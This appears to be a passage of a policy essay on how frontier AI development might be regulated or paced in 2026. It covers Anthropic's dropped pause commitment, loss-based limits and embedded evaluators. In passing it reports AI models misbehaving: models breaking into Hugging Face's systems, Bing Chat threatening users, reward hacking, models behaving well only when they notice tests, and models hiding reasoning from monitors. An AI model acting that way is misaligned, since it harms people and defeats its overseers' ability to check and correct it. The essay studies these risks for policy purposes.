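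The British rule about disproportionate costs is at most a partial compromise. It requires reasonable effort instead of a fixed result, but only for risks below the unacceptable level, so someone still has to estimate whether an AI model's risk is below that level.

### Would proof of danger come too late?

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example to explain the problem with waiting for evidence of harm. A system can have an excellent record until it fails, and that record may lead people to ignore the warnings.

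They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, but the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If governments act only on proof of danger, companies have a good reason not to look for it.

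Casper and colleagues add that industries have often asked for more evidence to delay regulation, and they quote a doctor who urged the US Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without it. They also found that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose. These are fair reasons to be suspicious, but the tobacco comparison is limited because researchers already had plenty of evidence by 1965 that smoking killed people. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe, so a person who asks for some is not necessarily stalling.

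Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can build its defences before any attack, so their approach doesn't amount to waiting. They also expect people to notice badly behaved systems early. If a robot robbed a shop because its owner had asked for paperclips as quickly as possible, the owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted a similar system with something important. This is probably true of products that organisations adopt gradually, but it is less reassuring about models that a developer is still testing, as OpenAI was when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

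The two camps are closer on what governments should do now. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what a developer may do from rules about the process it must follow. A ban on a food ingredient is an example of the first kind, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is an example of the second. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it strengthens the case for disclosure, because disclosure produces the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

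Even with all of these in place, a developer whose model had not been shown to be either safe or dangerous would have to decide what to do with it while waiting for more evidence. That decision should probably depend on whether the harm is likely to start small, as it may with cyberattacks. If the first incident might kill a million people, proof of danger would come too late.

### Where the law puts the burden

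European law comes closest to requiring proof of safety. The EU's AI Act, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and report serious incidents. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they have found the risks acceptable, and to explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They therefore have to make a case for safety, but they choose the criteria themselves, and the Code doesn't set a numerical limit.

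California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires less. A large frontier developer has to publish its safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It doesn't have to show that the risk is below any particular level or get the state's permission. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of disclosure rule. According to Frazier, the main duties of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

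The RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments that the governor negotiated before signing removed that ban.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that don't comply. Under a June 2026 House draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough would be judged against the expected benefits of its model, not against a fixed limit like the one for aircraft. Representative Jay Obernolte followed in July with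 the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of both development and deployment.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators negotiating their own version wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A power to block unsafe models doesn't settle who has the burden of proof, since a law could require the company to show that its model is safe or the government to show that it isn't. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the consumer group Public Citizen asked senators for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluations. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, also asked Congress to let states go further.

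None of this had become law when the Senate left Washington at the end of September. In the middle of the month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled by 29 September.

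That same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory. Senator Ted Cruz objected, as Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. One objection is enough to block a bill under that procedure, so we can infer little from the result about how many senators would have voted for it.

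Opponents of frontier development could also sue, but plaintiffs in civil cases ordinarily have to prove their claims. A group that asked a judge to halt development would therefore have to prove danger to get the outcome that a safety-first rule would produce. Public warnings from the companies' own leaders might help, but a statement that AI could threaten humanity does not show that any particular model will.

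## The case for going ahead on a published judgement of risk

A developer that can prove neither safety nor danger can make its best judgement of the risk, publish that judgement with its reasons, and go ahead if it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic took this approach on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause.

### What Anthropic wanted from the old policy

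When Anthropic announced the change, it listed four effects it had hoped for in 2023. First, its staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model and so build them faster. Second, other companies would copy the policy, and governments might eventually write parts of it into law. Third, when a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments that they needed to act too. Fourth, by the time models needed safeguards that no company could provide alone, governments would see the danger and help.

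Anthropic says the first two hopes largely came true. To meet its own requirements on chemical and biological weapons, the company built better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material. It began using this level of protection, called ASL-3, in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the EU began to require them.

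The other two mostly didn't. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, and even a long laboratory trial on biological risk gave ambiguous results. Anthropic added the safeguards anyway, but a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous will struggle to convince its rivals, or Congress, that everyone must act. Governments also moved slowly, and American policy turned towards competitiveness and growth.

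Anthropic says three pressures together made the old policy unworkable. The "zone of ambiguity" weakened the public case that AI is risky, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the policy's higher requirements by itself. As an example of the third, Anthropic cites the research institute RAND on SL5, the level of security a company would need to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could technically have kept its promise by defining the higher requirements so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

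### What replaced the promise to pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The table follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in early December.

| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
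| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
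| Sabotage important work, if it is misaligned and has wide access | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of large, top research teams | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and dangerous goals in the AI itself |

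Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it doesn't guarantee this. For automated research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry and can't promise any particular level of safety. So the gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is widest for the most powerful models. GovAI points out that Anthropic weakened none of its existing protections, but that security against state hackers, formerly a commitment for later models, is now only a recommendation.

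Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets non-binding goals with target dates, and the company reports publicly on whether it has met them. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal, a set of policy proposals on how fast AI development should go.

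The central change is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Under Anthropic's current rules, a report covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. It must describe the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards, and the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and disclose where the company departed from the safeguards described in the previous report. If Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

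The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, rests on eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This looks a lot like a safety case. But a developer with a safety case has to meet a fixed standard before it may proceed, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the risk is acceptable.

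Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of these reports. It must arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, requests one. It must also arrange one if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They see almost the whole report and may publish their criticisms, as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

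Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor at that level can make such an argument, in which case Anthropic will wait until its protections are as good as theirs. Both conditions will be hard to establish because companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models.

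### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the chance that it contributes to a catastrophe, whatever other companies do. Its marginal risk is how much it adds to the danger that other models and tools already create.

Suppose five companies offer equally capable and equally poorly guarded models. A terrorist group will choose one of them at random, and with its help will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a great many people this year. Without any model, it has no chance. The absolute risk from each model is 1 in 5,000. But if one company withdraws its model, the group will use another, and the overall risk will still be 1 in 1,000. The marginal risk from each model is therefore zero. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to the risk, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew their models.

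Anthropic's old policy committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, while the new one lets it argue from marginal risk if it meets certain conditions. If the company decides that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because of what its rivals are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. When marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

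These conditions make it harder for a company to hide the overall danger, but they don't reduce it. All five companies in the example could meet every condition, and the terrorists would be just as likely to succeed.

### Why a lone pause might make things worse

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and with it much of its influence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) acknowledges that no company had yet faced this situation but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

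The argument is strongest if rivals are close behind, less careful, and unaffected by what Anthropic does. The last condition is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of its influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which competitors adopt Anthropic's good practices because they don't want to lose recruits and customers. If that is right, competitors may also copy its bad practices, and the marginal risk of relaxing a safeguard includes the risk that others relax theirs. GovAI raises this worry about the new policy, since many companies modelled their frameworks on the old one.

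A pause might also be useful as a warning. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would get much less attention. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks that there is too little political will for this kind of restraint and that demanding too much can do harm. Who is right probably depends on how strong the evidence is, since a company that stopped while its tests were still ambiguous could easily seem to have panicked.

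Another argument for the change is that an honest judgement is better than a rule that people will bend. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had passed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt ruinously expensive safeguards or stop, so the company had a strong incentive to decide that it hadn't. GovAI thinks Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer more transparency in return. GovAI disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer the third option. It didn't expect Anthropic to pause under the old policy anyway.

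### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the old policy as binding. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects their complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold them to their commitments even if they were later tempted to break them. In an earlier online discussion, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

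The policy always allowed for revision and always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the clause much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. People therefore had good reason in 2023 to think the promise was close to unconditional, but by 2025 a careful reader should have doubted that.

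The new policy goes further than either clause. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals fell short. It now starts from a lower level and will raise it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz objects that this lets Anthropic be the first to pass a dangerous threshold without the safeguards it used to require, even when the added risk isn't small.

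Some Anthropic staff accept part of the criticism. Drake Thomas thinks the early text and many employees' statements made the promise look much firmer than it was, and calls this "pretty poor judgement", including his own. But he also thinks fixed thresholds with fixed consequences were a bad way to set safety policy, because they led the company to work on the wrong things. His colleague Sam Bowman says they misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

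Habryka and Mowshowitz object that Anthropic benefited from its promise, for example when it recruited people who cared about safety, and should lose some trust for dropping it. Neither wants the company to follow the old policy just because it once promised to. Habryka thinks the policy was unworkable and should never have been published, and Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change before it had to break the rule. Their complaint seems fair. The lost trust also affects the new policy, because outsiders who watched Anthropic abandon a firm commitment will put less weight on a roadmap of nonbinding goals.

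### Who checks the judgement

With the pause commitment gone, much depends on the people who write and approve the reports. Mowshowitz expects the conduct of rivals to become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead when stopping would be expensive. Kaplan has said that if competitors are all handling catastrophic risk responsibly, Anthropic will do as well or better. Mowshowitz replies that if every company is dangerously careless, being the least careless may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

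Chris Painter of METR likes the emphasis on public reporting but worries about losing a clear threshold for action. Danger could grow a little with each model, and no single report would look alarming enough for anyone to stop.

A change to the research thresholds illustrates the problem. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment if a model could replace an entry-level researcher. The new policy removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one, just as Anthropic was losing the ability to show that its models hadn't crossed the lower one. The company was hardly hiding this difficulty, which it had acknowledged two weeks earlier.

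GovAI also complains that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. It suggests some commitments that would burden the company little and wouldn't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for safety work, or board approval before the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Thomas replies that outsiders now have more to criticise, because they can ask whether Anthropic's safety measures are any good, whereas under the old policy they mostly asked whether it had kept its word. But criticism constrains the company less than a rule does, since the company can carry on despite it.

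Critics also think that Anthropic has done too little to change the politics it complains about. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, who argues that developers have a duty to create political will by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. GovAI argues more mildly that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. By November 2026 Anthropic was doing more of this. Amodei's essay proposes legislation to slow frontier development, though he still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

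### Revisions during 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. The May revision narrowed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that significantly help expert teams, and now covers models that can replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

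Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version of a report. But Anthropic no longer has to show the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees. The April and July revisions also changed the definition of the automated-research threshold. This affects oversight because Anthropic has to arrange a review only if a model is above that threshold or the Trust requests one. None of the four revisions restored a general commitment to pause.

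### What OpenAI allows itself

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision at the time.

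OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's present policy, because OpenAI starts from its full requirements and can relax them only after a competitor has released something dangerous. But the clause's test of overall risk is a test of marginal risk, and each of the five companies in the earlier example would pass it. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. In August it announced a rewrite, which could tighten or loosen the clause.

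### Holding back without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

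In April, Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so really hurt the company. Six weeks is probably too short to settle the matter, but it is some evidence against his view that Anthropic would always find a reason to continue. The decision was also entirely Anthropic's. Nothing in its policy would prevent it from starting to train in January with the new safeguards unfinished, except in the two situations in which it has promised to delay.

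## The case for slowing all developers together

Anthropic's six-week delay applies only to Anthropic, so its competitors can keep training during it. In 2026 several people inside the leading companies argued that all of these companies should slow down. In June the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, called for an option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI answered that governments must make that decision. Staff at the frontier laboratories backed pacing development in an open letter. Dario Amodei made more detailed proposals in September and November, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November.

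A joint slowdown is attractive when test results are unclear, because companies could agree to it without first settling what any one model can do, and use the extra time to find out. They would still need ways to measure the pace of development and to catch anyone who cheats.

### Amodei's September plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the damage could run to hundreds of billions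 of dollars.

Amodei now supports a slowdown, though he thinks it made little sense in 2023, when researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models weren't yet capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable of both, so researchers can learn from them. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

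His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. The steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

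Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called it a hoax.

### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they began training it, before they began using it internally and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a training run, an internal use or a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable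 model to build better ones, and they could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

That last requirement is much like the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every frontier developer. As before, one difficulty is that someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a government could avoid contested judgement calls, because so little is known about how to assess these risks. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own profits against everyone else's safety.

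The waiting period is the newest idea in the outline. Amodei says AI companies have used AI to improve their own work for years, for example to write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model might one day build its successor, which would build the next one, without any person understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks no company should do it. As a line between the two, he suggests requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

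Anthropic has started with a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI. According to Parekh, its staff may still use the model for safety and security work during the wait. Anthropic is also moving more than a hundred technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls all these measures experiments, so the company could drop them.

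Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He adds, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a company that follows the law should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care and someone gets hurt. The prospects for such a law improved when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. They take over in January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may not welcome their bills.

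### Measuring progress by prediction

Limiting the computing power used in a training run would be simple, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models they cover. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan thinks algorithms are improving so quickly that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding the threshold in a single run. These details come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

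Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, instead proposes measuring how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a large amount of text that the model hasn't seen.

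Pachocki published this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of the company's own code. He accepted that competitors would learn from it where OpenAI stood. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

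Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit and more likely to notice when someone is testing them. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

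OpenAI may not have long to agree on one. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732. If the loss keeps falling at METR's recent rate, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 about four months after it. The recent trend covers less than a year, so these dates are rough.

A loss limit has advantages over most capability tests. Developers can measure loss before the later stages of training, and it doesn't hit a ceiling as a test does when models answer every question correctly. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. But nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can help make a pathogen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

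Altman supports the proposal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes him calling Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The same article criticizes Anthropic for preferring capability tests without ever having named a specific measure. Four days later, Kaplan named several such measures.

### Kaplan's three objections

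Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their loss figures can be compared only between models from the same company.

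| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but not o3, which was considerably more capable, so limiting loss alone has a serious weakness. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate the size of this problem using reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, since companies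 that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Kaplan's next objection is that a company could make its loss worse than it should be. It might change how it winds down a training run, or add a second training objective, without doing much harm to the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. But a company that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results.

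*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its average loss is infinite too. Any auditor would notice this, but subtler tricks might be hard to tell from ordinary research decisions.

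Even honest companies would have to agree on how to measure loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second model seems much closer to the limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and they are probably right. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this particular difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble a shared set of text.

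Kaplan's last objection is that a loss limit might make models more dangerous, because companies would start from smaller, cheaper pretrained models and rely on very intensive reinforcement learning. If the rewards are flawed, intensive training can teach a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended. Anthropic runs thousands of these training exercises, and flawed ones contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

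As evidence, Kaplan gives results from automated alignment audits of four models that went through the later stages of training together. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. So the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, and the same pattern would appear if a model behaved well only because it had noticed the test. Four models are also too few to settle whether stronger pretraining improves behaviour.

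OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of what the models are doing. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that the AI models that do the monitoring will also improve. They may, but this relies on better AI to supervise better AI, and limiting pretraining was meant to give people time to find out whether that works.

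Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- a capability index for finished models
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research still involves people.

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also thinks the share of development work that AI does and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual scores. Using several measures makes cheating harder, but it also gives companies more to argue about. Kaplan's list sets no thresholds at which anyone would have to stop.

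### Slowing research as well as models

A company barred from training a better model can still work out how to train one. Larsen and colleagues call these unused discoveries an overhang. If the company breaks the agreement, or the limit expires, it can catch up very quickly, and so can anyone who steals the discoveries. They support a loss limit anyway, provided that a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay, and that companies could improve a flawed standard over time.

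The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and development. This would slow the discoveries themselves, but it would create its own overhang, because a company could switch the computers back to research at any time.

The group has also estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay two milestones: AI that can do all AI research as well as top human researchers, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. These are Lifland's median estimates:

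| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. All these figures depend on a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement. Still, it makes sense that keeping a new AI model out of the research process would matter more than starting one training run late.

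### Who would check

Outsiders normally see only the models a company releases, which may not be its best. In November 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest released model, scored 179.4. Any limit on the frontier would have to cover unreleased models like this, and someone outside the company would have to know they exist.

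This is the main job of embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. They would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

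OpenAI followed in November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. These terms are looser than a bank regulator would accept. An assessor can't vouch for anything outside the agreed scope, and even a short delay could matter if the finding concerned a model about to start work on its successor.

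Some limits would be much easier to check than others. With access to the right records, evaluators could probably confirm that Anthropic's researchers had kept a new model out of capability research for 14 days. To check a loss limit, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. Even with full access, they couldn't determine for certain whether a model is aligned, since the company's own staff have full access and don't know either. Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI also can't see what developers elsewhere are doing.

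### What companies may lawfully agree

Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In the United States the likely obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A deal to hold back better products could well count as such an agreement, even if the companies' motives were good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe work.

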